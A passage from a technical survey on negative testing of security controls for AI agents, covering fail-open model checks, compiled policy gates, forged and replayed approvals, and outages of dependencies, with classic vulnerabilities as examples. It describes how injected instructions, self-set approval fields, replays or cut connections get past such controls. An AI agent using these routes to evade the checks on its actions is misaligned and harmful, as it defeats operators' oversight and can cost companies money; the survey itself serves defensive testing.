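STORM, a research system that drafts encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether the user's topic is appropriate. The model is supposed to answer "Yes." or to answer "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and approves it otherwise. Weng and colleagues point out that a lowercase "no" or a refusal therefore counts as approval. The worst topics are presumably the most likely to make a model refuse, so they would get through.

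STORM fails closed if the request to the model raises an exception, because the code then shows the user a message that the topic is inappropriate. A tester who only disconnected the model would therefore miss the flaw. To find it, the tester has to supply a reply that arrives normally but contains unexpected text.

Reversing the test so that the code approves only replies that begin with "Yes" would be safer, but not safe enough. The table compares this rule with STORM's rule and with one that requires the exact answer.

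| Model's reply | Reject if it begins with "No" (STORM) | Approve if it begins with "Yes" | Approve only "Yes." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. | approves | approves | approves |
| No. It violates reason 2. | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| no | approves | rejects | rejects |
| I can't help with that. | approves | rejects | rejects |
| (empty) | approves | rejects | rejects |
| Yes, it violates reason 2. | approves | approves | rejects |

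STORM's check screens the topic of an article, so a mistake there is unlikely to do much damage. A refund control that used the same rule would approve a 450-dollar refund whenever the model's reply was blank.

### How many of the gaps an attacker could use

Weng and colleagues screened all 1,697 gaps in contracts by hand for ones that could let a bad value reach code that would act on it. The bad value could come from an attacker who controls something the model reads, such as a web page, or from the model's own mistake. The team judged 290 gaps technically exploitable, including 23 of the 146 cases of fail-open handling.

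They then asked what would happen to each attack path if the code enforced the missing condition and nothing else changed. Fixing the fail-open handling would have narrowed one path and broken none. In 26 of the exploitable gaps, the program ran whatever action the model proposed without checking that it was permitted. Adding that check, by contrast, would have broken 19 paths and narrowed four.

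A likely reason is that an attacker who can influence the model's reply can aim for a well-formed reply that calls for the harmful action, rather than an empty or garbled one. A program that rejects empty replies will still accept the well-formed one. Fail-open handling is common in agent software, but on this evidence attacks seldom succeed because of it.

The screening leaves out some cases that matter to an operator. It excluded gaps that need a non-default setting, which seems to include Gemini CLI's opt-in enforcer, and defects in parsing or retry code that all of a program's outputs share. It also considered only bad values from an attacker or a mistaken model. If an operator turns on the enforcer to stop certain tool calls and the model's service goes down, those calls will run even without an attack.

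Weng and colleagues identified 60 mechanisms, across all kinds of gaps, by which a missing condition could cause harm. In runtime tests, 38 of them triggered. A small code fix stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and every variant in 23 of them.

### Rules in ordinary code

Ordinary code can check much of a typical policy without a model's judgement, such as whether one number exceeds another or whether an order exists. *Reason Less, Verify More* tests this approach on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out requests even when the policy forbids them. Before the agent changes a booking, short functions called gates compare the proposed call with the booking database and reject it if it breaks a rule.

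With four gates in place, GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, completed 42.0% of 250 runs correctly, up from 29.6% without them. A repetition with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Blocking actions can raise the success rate because a forbidden cancellation puts the database in the wrong state and makes the task fail, whereas a rejection lets the agent try something else. In one task, a customer lies to obtain a cancellation. The gate checks the booking record, so the lie doesn't affect its decision. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while each configuration without them did so at most once in 16.

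The gates varied greatly in quality. The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, all correctly, and produced nearly all of the gain. The baggage gate rejected 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop is within the range of chance, but much of it came from a bug that made the gates block corrected requests.

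The gates also fail open. If one raises an exception, the surrounding software records the error and allows the call, so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. That may be sensible in a benchmark, but a company that used the same design for refunds would pay out whenever a gate crashed. A tester should therefore make each gate raise an exception and check that the payment stops.

### Compiling a written policy

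Someone has to write and update the rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model for part of this work. The model translates a written policy into rules before the agent goes into service, choosing conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. Ordinary code then checks the rules for defects and applies them without calling a model. The code relies on facts from tool results and from what the user has said, and ignores the agent's own claims.

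On τ²-bench, the resulting gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because the gate would score well against its own rules. Part of the airline result reflects the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without it. The agent still completed more airline tasks with the gate, 47.6% compared with 39.2%, though that difference on its own could be chance. The gain was statistically significant when measured as success in two, three or four attempts at the same task. The success rate on retail tasks barely changed.

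Another version used a language model to judge each state-changing call. Its task success did not differ significantly from the gate's, but its runs took 74% longer and needed 347 extra model calls over 250 simulations. With a locally hosted model as the judge, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% under the gate.

### Rules that never fire

A NOMOS rule is either a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds, or a prohibition, which blocks a call only while its condition holds. The two types match Saltzer and Schroeder's distinction between permission and exclusion. Only a precondition blocks the call when a fact is missing, so the compiler generally uses preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

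A prohibition can also be attached to a tool that never supplies the information the prohibition needs. One rule in NOMOS forbids sending things to unknown recipients by checking an argument called `recipient`. The compiler attached it to an e-mail tool whose argument is called `recipients`, so the rule never found a recipient to check and never refused an e-mail.

Yu and colleagues encountered this mistake on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In its workplace-chat tasks, attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases, each through a tool whose rule couldn't fire. They added a check that compares the argument a rule reads with the arguments a tool accepts, and substitutes a broader rule where the two don't match. Successful attacks fell to zero. However, the broader rule refuses any target the user didn't name, and the agent's success rate on legitimate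 tasks was 90.5% without any gate, 57.1% with the gate before the check was added, and 14.3% afterward.

Some faulty rules block too much instead. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate the user, so the agent could never do anything. In an experiment with all the compiler's checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A tester can find both kinds of fault by checking that every rule blocks one forbidden call and allows one permitted call.

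### What code removes and what remains

Once the rules are in code, the control no longer depends on a model's reply, which might be empty, unreadable or a refusal. The same call with the same facts always gets the same verdict, and persuasive text on a web page can't change it. The rule can still crash, lack a fact, read the wrong argument or misstate the policy. For example, one NOMOS rule blocked a cabin upgrade for airline customers that the policy allowed.

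Rules also can't enforce a policy clause that nobody has turned into a rule. Of the 40 retail violations that got past NOMOS, 21 broke one of two clauses that hadn't been compiled into rules. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent made the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the written policy permitted.

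Rules that match text can miss commands they are meant to catch. In Claude Code, an operator can require a person's approval for any command that begins with `git push`, which uploads code. Anthropic warns that this rule misses the command if an option comes before "push". Simple rules also cannot enforce policies that depend on a judgement, such as whether a complaint is reasonable.

A control can combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. Claude Code applies fixed deny rules before it runs the classifier, and the classifier can't override them. A refund control could check the credential, the threshold, the daily cap and the stop switch in code, and use the model only to judge whether the complaint is reasonable. A tester can check this by replacing the model with a stub that always returns ALLOW and confirming that a refund over the daily cap still doesn't go through.

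## Forged and replayed credentials and approvals

A control can apply its rules correctly and still allow the wrong refund if it accepts a false record of who asked or who agreed. The manager who approves a 450-dollar refund isn't present when the agent requests it, so the control has only a record of the approval, which may have passed through the agent. Someone could have forged that record, altered it after the manager approved the refund, or already used it for another payment.

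Digital signatures help with the first two problems. The manager's software computes a signature from the record and a private key that only the manager holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes even one character of the record, the check fails.

### What the control must verify

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular record, but not that the holder may approve refunds or that the record is about this refund. The control must verify six things, and each needs its own negative test.

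| What the control verifies | What the tester presents |
|---|---|
| Signature | an approval signed with a key that isn't the manager's |
| Issuer | an approval properly signed by an employee who may not approve refunds |
| Intended recipient | an approval issued for the company's practice system |
| Expiry | an approval that ran out yesterday |
| Action and arguments | an approval for a different amount, customer or order |
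| First use | an approval that has already paid for a refund |

In each test, everything except the item being tested should be genuine. If a tester presents an approval with a bad signature, a past expiry date and the wrong amount, a control that checks only the date will still refuse it, and the tester won't learn whether it checks the signature or the amount.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) puts most of this list into a single signed permission called a grant. The grant specifies the user, the calling program, the action with its exact arguments, when the grant is valid, and which gateway, or enforcement point, may accept it. It also refers to an allowance that the gateway can use only once.

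### A check that the program jumped over

In February 2014, Apple fixed a flaw (CVE-2014-1266) in the software that iPhones, iPads and Macs used for encrypted connections. When a device connects to a website, the site sends a certificate that identifies it. In some types of connection, the site also sends a temporary key, signed with the private key that matches the certificate. The device has to check that signature because anyone can copy the certificate.

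Adam Langley's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) traces the mistake in Apple's published source code. The function that checks the signature works in steps. If a step fails, the instruction `goto fail` sends the program to the end of the function, which returns an error code. After one step, the instruction appears twice in a row. The first runs only if the step failed, but the second runs even if the step succeeded, so the program skips the remaining steps, including the check of the signature itself. The error code still means "no error", so the device accepts the connection.

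Steven Bellovin's *Goto Fail* (2014) describes how, under certain conditions, an attacker in the middle of the connection could read all the traffic.

A tester who presented a bad certificate would have missed the flaw, because the certificate check was separate and still worked. Langley set up a public server that sent genuine certificates but signed the temporary key with an unrelated private key. Any device that could load the server's page had the flaw. Automating this test takes more work, because it requires a second implementation of the protocol that can send deliberately invalid messages. The Chromium browser project had such an implementation, but Langley, who worked on Chromium, could not recall a test for exactly this mistake. The two compilers Langley tried gave no warning about the unreachable code, even with the option that is supposed to turn on all warnings.

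A company can test its own refund control more easily because it can issue approvals itself. It can sign an approval with the wrong key and leave everything else in it unchanged.

### Checks that the sender controlled

Many web services identify users with JSON Web Tokens, short signed records that might state that the bearer has logged in as an administrator. Each token begins with a header that names the algorithm used to sign it. One permitted value is "none", meant for tokens whose integrity the system has already verified another way.

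McLean (2015) reported in *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries* that several libraries treated a token marked "none" as if they had verified its signature. Spilman (2015) noted in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries* that they did so even when the calling program had supplied a key for the check. Anyone could therefore forge a token with any contents.

Most libraries then began to reject tokens that used "none" whenever the caller supplied a key. McLean thought this was a good idea but pointed out that it did not fix the underlying problem. The header is part of the token, so a library that uses the header to select the verification method lets the sender of an unverified token choose how it is verified.

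The second flaw McLean found has the same cause. Some algorithms sign with a private key and verify with a public one, while others use one secret key for both. If the token's header named a secret-key algorithm when the server expected a public-key one, some libraries used the public key as the secret key. Anyone who knew the public key could then forge a token.

McLean recommended that the calling program state which algorithm it expects. A test suite can check this by presenting a token under every algorithm the control doesn't use and requiring the control to refuse each one. Testing only "none" would have missed the second flaw.

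A flaw in libssh let clients log in to servers built with it without any credentials (CVE-2018-10933). Developers use this library to build clients and servers for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Normally the client asks to log in, the server checks its credentials, and the server replies that the login has succeeded. According to libssh's *Authentication bypass in server code*, the client could send the success message itself instead of a request, and the server would treat the client as logged in. Peter Winter-Smith, in *Technical Advisory*, describes the result as a client setting the server's own record of the session to "authenticated". Every version from 0.6 onwards had the flaw until the project released 0.8.4 and 0.7.6, which Meissner (2018) announced to a security mailing list on 16 October 2018 in *CVE-2018-10933*.

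Testing with a wrong password wouldn't have revealed this, because the client never sent a password. The test has to send a message that is legitimate in itself but comes from the wrong party. In a refund control, the equivalent mistake is to read the approval status from the agent's own request. An agent could then approve its own refunds by filling in a field, or a web page could persuade it to do so. He and Yu's design prevents this by not counting a statement such as `approved=true` in a tool's response as an approval. To test the refund control, the tester has the agent submit a $450 refund marked as approved, with no approval on file, and checks that no money leaves the account.

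### A signature that fits every message

Java's flaw (CVE-2022-21449) is different because the program did run the check, with the right algorithm and key. The flaw affected versions 15, 17 and 18. OpenJDK (2022), the project that develops Java's open-source code, fixed it in April 2022.

The flaw concerned ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Write *h* for a number computed from the message, *Q* for the signer's public key and *G* for a fixed point that everyone uses. *Q* and *G* are points on a curve, and *x* takes the first coordinate of a point. The signature is valid if:

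$$r = x\left(s^{-1}h\,G + s^{-1}r\,Q\right)$$

Zero has no inverse, so the software should first reject any signature in which *r* or *s* is zero. Java left out that step. Hanno Böck explains in a security newsletter that the result then depends on how a program calculates inverses, and that Java's method gave zero as the inverse of zero. If both numbers are zero, the right side of the equation becomes zero, so the program compares zero with zero and accepts the signature for any message and key. Bruce Schneier's *Java Cryptography Implementation Mistake Allows Digital-Signature Forgeries* (2022) quotes Neil Madden, who discovered the flaw, comparing such a signature to "a blank ID card".

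Intel's login page had a similar weakness, because a blank response left the firmware with no characters to compare. Testers often alter a signed message or sign it with the wrong key, but neither produces a zero, and random signatures are extremely unlikely to. Testers have to add extreme values to the suite deliberately, and can get them from published collections.

An application could have passed a test with a signature of two zeros and still been open to other forgeries. Connect2id, a company that makes login software, looked at applications that used Nimbus JOSE+JWT, a Java library for web tokens. A conversion step in the library stopped only the best-known forgery, in which both numbers in the signature are zero. Other harmful values could still reach Java's faulty check, although people had thought the step stopped them all.

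### Why replay needs memory

Replay is presenting a once-valid credential or approval again, or for a different action. An attacker who has a genuine approval can do this without forging anything, and an agent can do it by mistake when it repeats a call.

A signature check depends only on the record, the signature and the key, so an approval that passes once will pass again when it is replayed. An expiry date limits how long the approval works but not how many times it can be used. To refuse a replay, the control has to store which approvals have already been used.

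Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the two parts of the decision separately. Each request carries a time *t* and a nonce *n*, which is a value meant for one use only. The gateway keeps a set *N* of the nonces it has already accepted. Given a public statement *x* about the request and a cryptographic proof *π*, it decides as follows:

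$$\mathrm{accept} \iff \mathrm{verify}(x,\pi) \,\land\, n \notin N \,\land\, t_{\min} \le t \le t_{\max}$$

After accepting a request, the gateway adds *n* to *N*, which makes the second condition false if anyone presents the same proof again. The first condition gives the same result every time. The proof must cover the nonce; otherwise an attacker could attach a fresh nonce to a used proof.

The control should also mark the approval as used before it pays. If it pays first and crashes before marking the approval, the approval still looks unused after the restart, and the company can pay again. If it marks the approval first and then crashes, the customer may be left without a refund and somebody has to sort it out, but the company hasn't paid twice on one approval. For the same reason, the mark has to survive a restart. He and Yu add that restoring an old copy of the store could make used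 approvals valid again.

Marking first isn't enough when two requests arrive together. Suppose the control runs as two processes, A and B, and each receives the same approval:

1. A looks up the approval and finds no mark.
2. B looks it up and finds no mark either.
3. A marks it as used and pays 450 dollars.
4. B marks it as used and pays 450 dollars.

Both processes followed the rule, and the company has paid 900 dollars. The lookup and the mark therefore have to be one indivisible operation that adds the mark only if none exists and reports whether it did. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes aiAuthZ, a gateway for AI agents that handles nonces this way.

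The processes must also share one store. aiAuthZ comes with a simpler store for development that works only within a single process. Kodathala warns that if an operator runs several processes without a shared store, the gateway will accept replays that the operator believes it rejects. A test suite running against one process can't detect this, so the tester has to start at least two and send the same message to each.

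### A used code with a space after it

Vault, HashiCorp's software for managing passwords and keys, checks time-based one-time codes, the short numbers that an authenticator app displays for a limited time. It stores each used code to prevent reuse. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-17* (August 2025) disclosed that a user could still reuse a code within its validity period by adding whitespace, such as a space, to the end (CVE-2025-6014).

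Vault hadn't converted the codes to a standard form before storing them. The check for correctness evidently ignored an added space, but the check for reuse treated the code with the space as a new one. HashiCorp fixed the flaw in version 1.20.1 and four enterprise releases by making Vault check the length of codes strictly.

If a tester had entered exactly the same code twice, Vault would have refused the second attempt. A replay test should therefore also resubmit the approval with changes that might not affect its verification but might keep the control from matching it to an approval already used. In the refund control, the test could change the capitalization of the approval number, the order of the fields or the number of the request that the approval came with. The control should refuse every variation.

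KedgeFlow's design tries to prevent such mismatches by converting each record to one fixed sequence of bytes before signing it, and by attaching the mark to the underlying allowance instead of the request. Neither a new request number nor a replacement grant creates a new allowance. If a replacement becomes active before anyone has used the original, the original stops working.

### One approval for 450 dollars

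Suppose a manager approves a 450-dollar refund for one order. The tester presents the approval twice, then tries to get 540 dollars with it. Next, the tester obtains a second approval, for a 450-dollar refund on another order, and tries to get 540 dollars the first time they use it. The table shows what a sound control does.

| Request | Signature | Matches the approval | Already used | Result | Total paid |
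|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 dollars, first approval | good | yes | no | mark and pay | 450 |
| 450 dollars, first approval again | good | yes | yes | refuse | 450 |
| 540 dollars, first approval | good | no | yes | refuse | 450 |
| 540 dollars, second approval | good | no | no | refuse | 450 |
| 540 dollars, second approval edited to say 540 | bad | yes | no | refuse | 450 |
| 450 dollars, second approval unedited | good | yes | no | mark and pay | 900 |

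The third request doesn't test the amount check well, because its approval has already been used and a control that never compared the amounts would still refuse it. Testing the comparison requires an unused approval, as in the fourth request. In the fifth, somebody has changed the approval to match the requested amount, so the control has to detect the change by checking the signature.

The last request confirms that the second approval was valid, so an unrelated defect didn't cause the two refusals before it. It also shows that those refusals didn't use up the approval. If a mismatched request used up an approval, an agent could block a customer's refund by getting the amount wrong once.

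To test simultaneous use, the tester gets a third approval and sends many copies of the same correct request at once. The total should rise by exactly 450 dollars. A faulty control may still pass, because the error occurs only if one process looks up the approval before another has marked it as used. The tester should therefore repeat the test many times, with a new approval each time.

Single-use approvals also affect honest mistakes. If a payment goes through but the reply is lost, the agent doesn't know whether the customer has the money and may try again. A sound control refuses because the approval is already marked as used. It also refuses if the payment never went through, so the customer has to wait until someone checks with the payment system. He and Yu accept this delay. Their gateway reports the outcome as unknown and still counts the allowance as used, because a lost reply doesn't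 show that the payment failed.

None of this prevents a double payment if the manager approves the same refund twice. Each approval has its own allowance, so each can pay 450 dollars once. He and Yu leave it to the issuer of the approvals to detect that both are for the same refund. A tester can request two refund approvals for the same order and check whether the company issues both and pays on both.

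### KedgeFlow's twelve scenarios

Three agent systems published in 2026 include tests for forgery or replay, and each system's developers designed its tests. KedgeFlow has the most detailed results. Its test action is taking a mock server out of service ("draining a node"), and the mock records each change. A script acts as a compromised agent and always sends the harmful request, so the results measure how the gateway behaves but not how often an attack would fool a real model.

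He and Yu used twelve scenarios to test the boundary between the agent and the server. They separately counted approvals, grants, used allowances, requests that reached the server, and actual changes, so a reader can see where each attempt stopped.

| Scenarios | Number | Allowances used | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid approval: planted instruction, forged approval in a tool's response, no grant, invalid grant | 4 | 0 | 0 |
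| Real approval misused: different server, different arguments, edited grant, grant meant for another gateway | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same call 32 times at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A second call after a lost reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful action that the policy permits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three attempts to reach the server without the gateway | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four misused approvals closely match the checks for signature, recipient, action and arguments. Each scenario starts with fresh approvals and a fresh server, so use in an earlier scenario can't cause a refusal. In the lost-reply scenario, the gateway refused the second call even though it had a new request number. Under the permissive policy, the harmful change went through with a valid grant.

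He and Yu also tested the shared record on its own. Groups of 32 or 128 clients competed for one, eight or 32 allowances, and every client tried to claim each allowance. Of the 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, exactly 82 succeeded, and the other 6,478 were refused because the allowance was gone. None failed because of a connection error, which would also have prevented a second claim but without showing that the record works. The suite also fails if the real database is missing, whereas many suites would skip those tests and report success.

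These results are good for the cases tried, but the test conditions were easy. He and Yu ran all three copies of the database on one workstation and didn't crash any component or cut the copies off from each other. They list five moments when a crash would leave the record incomplete, but they identified these from the code and didn't test them. The program that decided whether to approve a request was a small stand-in. The code for the bypass attempts already had the server's credential, so those attempts don't show whether a real agent could steal it.

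### aiAuthZ's 58 cases

aiAuthZ checks the person behind the agent. Every message from a user carries a code computed with a secret key that the user and the gateway share. The code covers the user, the session, the content of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway checks that the time is within a window, 300 seconds by default, then that the code is right, and then that the nonce is new. A refusal states which of the three checks failed, which lets a tester confirm that a replayed message failed because of its nonce and not, say, because the clock was wrong.

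All 58 cases in Kodathala's suite pass. They cover codes and nonces, the link between a session and its user, the policy rules, attempts to edit or delete log entries, and forged receipts, among other things. Kodathala gives only the total, so it's unclear how many cases concern replay. There might be just a few, since the suite covers so many functions.

In a separate experiment, Kodathala ran nine documented cases of agents misbehaving through the full policy and through a reduced version that checks a call's arguments but not who sent the message. The full policy blocked all nine, and the reduced version blocked four. In the other five, someone posing as the owner asked for a tool that the owner may use, so the arguments passed the check. The experiment supports checking identity, but Kodathala wrote both versions, modeling the reduced one on Uchibeke's system rather than running Uchibeke's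 code.

aiAuthZ protects the user's message against replay, but not the tool call. Once a message is verified, the agent can make calls for a limited time by quoting the message's identifier, subject to the policy and to rate limits on each tool. Kodathala describes no rule limiting a message to one call, so if a user writes "please refund this order", an agent that calls the refund tool twice might pay twice, even though nobody replayed the message. A company that wanted one payment per approval would need a separate identifier for the payment itself, and a test that repeats the tool call under a single message.

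### A proof that leaves replay to the gateway

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built their proof of concept around a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an agent show that its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts behind it. The gateway checks the proof and separately keeps the set of used nonces. They argue informally that the chance of a successful replay has an upper limit:

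$$P(\text{replay}) \le P(\text{false proof accepted}) + \varepsilon_{\text{gateway}}$$

The first term is tiny if the cryptography is sound. The second is the chance that the gateway fails to keep or check its record of nonces, which cryptography cannot reduce. If that record is broken, the operator has no protection against replay, even with a flawless proof system.

The paper lists seven representative test cases. The gateway should accept one, a valid request, and reject the other six: a wrong secret, a substituted identity, a changed request, private facts that don't satisfy the policy, a used nonce and altered public values. Only the used-nonce case tests replay, and it presents the nonce again after its first use rather than in two simultaneous requests. The authors present the list as a preliminary strategy, not a complete security evaluation, and give no pass counts. With a simultaneous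 replay test added, it would be a reasonable starting list for another system.

The prototype also covers less than the design. It ties the proof to the agent's whole plan instead of each action and its target, and it doesn't yet tie the proof to the circumstances of the request. A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what it proved was permitted. An agent that holds the payment system's password could prove that a $450 refund is permitted, then ask that system for $540.

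KedgeFlow narrows this gap by keeping the password away from the agent. The gateway that checks the request also sends the request to the tool. Whichever design a company uses, a tester can change the amount after the control accepts the approval but before the payment system receives the request, then look for 540 dollars in the ledger.

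## Broken dependencies and the cost of refusing

If the database that holds the stop switches crashes or the policy engine stops responding, a refund control can't determine whether to allow a refund, even one with a genuine, unused approval. This can happen without an attack, such as when a disk fills up, a network link drops, or somebody restarts the wrong server. If the control fails closed, it refuses refunds it would normally allow, and customers wait until someone repairs the fault.

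### Crashes, hangs and slowdowns

When a database crashes, its connections usually close and the control gets an error almost at once, but if the database hangs, the connection stays open and no reply arrives. A hung database looks the same as one that is about to reply, so the control needs a time limit after which it treats the lack of a reply as a failure.

The program waiting for a response has to enforce the time limit itself. Shaw's Oathpost set its database to abandon any statement after five seconds and any wait for a lock after two. When Shaw froze the database, neither limit took effect because the database itself was supposed to enforce them, so requests already in progress kept waiting. Oathpost stayed responsive only because it accepts at most 64 requests at a time and immediately refuses any more.

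A full disk causes a different problem, because the control can still read but can no longer write. Suppose the refund control checks that an approval is unused, tries to mark it as used, ignores the write error and pays the refund. Until somebody frees disk space, the agent can use the same approval repeatedly.

Recovery can also be dangerous. Open Policy Agent, the policy engine in Oathpost, restarts after a crash with no policy loaded. A control that treated an empty policy as "no restrictions" would fail open just as the outage ended. Oathpost checks the policy version on every request, and Shaw thinks this check reloaded the policy after each crash.

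Killing a process tests only the case where an error arrives promptly. A tester should also freeze the process, delay its network traffic and fill its disk, and should keep sending forbidden refunds for a while after repairing each fault.

### An outage that attackers arranged

The most serious documented case involves a login system. *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication*, a March 2022 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes a break-in at a non-governmental organisation that began as early as May 2021. The organisation used Duo, a Cisco product that requires a second proof of identity after the password.

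The attackers guessed the weak password of a dormant account and enrolled their own device for it, which Duo's default settings allowed. A known Windows flaw gave them administrator rights. They used those rights to change a file on a domain controller, a server that manages logins, so that requests meant for Duo's server never left the machine. Duo's software for Windows let users in by default if it couldn't reach its server, so a password alone was now enough. The attackers then read the organisation's cloud storage and e-mail.

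A default like this makes some sense if outages are accidental and short, but here the attackers decided when the outage began and how long it lasted. CISA notes that any product of this kind can fail open, and advises organisations to check whether their settings allow it. The negative test is to block the connection to the second-factor server and confirm that a correct password alone doesn't log anyone in.

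An agent that can run commands on the same machine as its enforcement point might be able to cut the connection to the decision point in a similar way. A tester can try this with the agent's own permissions.

### Reading an outage as something else

Craft CMS, a system for managing websites, had a flaw that appeared only while its database was unreachable (CVE-2026-92591). According to the advisory in GCVE, versions 5.0.0 to 5.10.12 treated a failed database connection as a sign that Craft was not yet installed. This opened parts of the installer to visitors without an account, including a function that could reveal secrets such as the database password. An attacker needed a session from before the outage and could not cause the outage through the flaw itself. Craft fixed the flaw in version 5.10.13.

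CI4MS, another content management system, had almost the same flaw. As OSV's *CVE-2026-39393* (2026) explains, the guard that closes the setup wizard after installation relied on a cached copy of the site's settings. If the cached copy had expired and the database was unreachable, the guard failed open. A tester who only disconnected the database would have seen the guard hold until the cached copy expired, so the test also has to clear the cache.

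Neither program had a separate result for "cannot tell". A refund control would make the same mistake if it treated an unreachable approval store as a new installation that needs no approvals yet.

### A fallback with its own flaw

When a dependency breaks, some systems switch to a second way of checking instead of refusing everyone or letting everyone in. Okta (2024), which sells login services, disclosed a flaw in such a fallback. Okta can check a password against a customer's own user directory through a connector program. If the connector was down or overloaded, Okta could instead compare the login with a key stored from an earlier successful login.

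Okta computed that key from the user's ID, username and password with Bcrypt, an algorithm that ignores everything after the first 72 bytes of its input. A long username could push the password past that limit, so that the key no longer depended on it. This would explain the flaw, though Okta's advisory doesn't describe the mechanism. The flaw affected only usernames of 52 characters or more, and only where the customer did not require a second factor. It existed from 23 July to 30 October 2024, when Okta found it internally and switched to another algorithm.

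The system would have rejected a wrong password as usual while the connector was working. To find the flaw, a tester had to try a wrong password while the connector was unreachable, using an unusually long username whose owner had logged in before. A fallback is in effect a second control, so it needs all the negative tests repeated with the main route unavailable.

### A scan that failed in plain sight

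The open-source agent OpenClaw scans plugins for security problems before installing them. In versions up to 2026.3.28, a failed scan didn't block the installation (CVE-2026-41377). The project rated the flaw low severity because an operator still had to choose an untrusted plugin and could see that the scan had failed. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.31. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) lists no known exploitation.

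The low rating is fair if a person reads the warning. If a script or another agent installs the plugin, a warning may not stop the installation. A tester should make the scanner crash and, in a separate test, make it hang, checking each time whether the plugin was installed.

### Failure settings in three systems

Infrastructure software often lets the operator choose what happens when a check fails. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of computers, can send requested changes to outside services for checking. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls these services admission webhooks. Envoy, a proxy that passes requests between programs, can check with an outside service whether a request is authorised. Oathpost's client library does the same for an agent's tool calls.

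| | Kubernetes | Envoy | Oathpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that fails closed | `Fail` | `failure_mode_allow: false` | `closed` |
| Setting that fails open | `Ignore` | `failure_mode_allow: true` | `open_with_alert` |
| Default | closed | closed | open |
| Default time limit | 10 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |

The source for the Kubernetes default is a set of conference slides, Notist's *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*, and the source for the Envoy default is interface documentation on pkg.go.dev for an older version. When a webhook exceeds its time limit, Kubernetes applies the same failure policy as for any other error, so a hang has the same result as a crash, but later.

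An installed product can override its platform's default. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, version 2.10 of KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program run, overrides the Kubernetes default by registering its checks with `Ignore`, so that changes can continue while the checking service is down. The example configuration in caas-team's *webhookController.mutatingWebhookConfiguration* also uses `Ignore`. A tester therefore has to break the webhook in the cluster as installed to see how it behaves.

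If a control fails open, its time limit also determines how often it skips the check. Envoy's *External Authorization* gives the default limit as 200 milliseconds and suggests raising it for services that need time to warm up. In Shaw's runs without faults, the slowest 1% of decisions typically took more than 245 milliseconds. A proxy that waited 200 milliseconds for such a decision point and let requests through on error would skip the check for at least one call in a hundred, even with nothing broken.

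Clients can sometimes trigger the error themselves. An Envoy advisory on GitHub describes how clients using a particular connection protocol could make Envoy send invalid queries to the authorisation service. With `failure_mode_allow` set to true, Envoy responded to the error by letting the client past the check, even though the service was running normally.

### Thirteen faults in one decision point

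Shaw measured what happens inside an agent's decision point when the services it depends on break. Oathpost doesn't release a decision until it has stored a record of it. For each request, it works through seven steps:

1. Check that it and the policy engine have the same version of the policy.
2. Read the counters, such as calls per minute, from the in-memory store.
3. Look up the tool and the target of the call in the database.
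4. Evaluate the policy in both engines, which must agree on every rule.
5. Check delegated permissions, stop switches, approvals and the budget.
6. Write the decision to the log and wait for the database to confirm it.
7. Send the answer.

Some roles tolerate counter failures. Otherwise, if a step fails, the client gets an error instead of a decision. The client library then refuses the call or lets it run, depending on the role's failure setting.

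The log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and ∥ means joining two pieces of data, the fingerprint is:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. But if the newest entries disappear, the remaining chain is still consistent. Shaw therefore had the client keep its own list of the answers it received, and a separate program compared that list with the chain after each run.

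Shaw ran the system five times with each of 13 faults and five times without any, for 70 runs. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests per second, and most faults lasted from the 20th second to the 40th. Half of the requests were permitted calls by a role set to fail closed. The rest were forbidden calls by a role in "observe" mode, in which Oathpost records a denial but lets the call run.

The clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. Each of those decisions appeared in the chain exactly once, and every decision in the chain had been requested. The table shows what happened to the other requests. It also shows decisions that arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time the client library would have timed out.

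| Fault (five runs each) | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Late decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database shut down | 2,792 | 0 | 0 | 213 |
| Database killed | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Network cut, then restored | 2,573 | 49 | 45 | 177 |
| Network cut, then connections reset | 2,570 | 39 | 2 | 194 |
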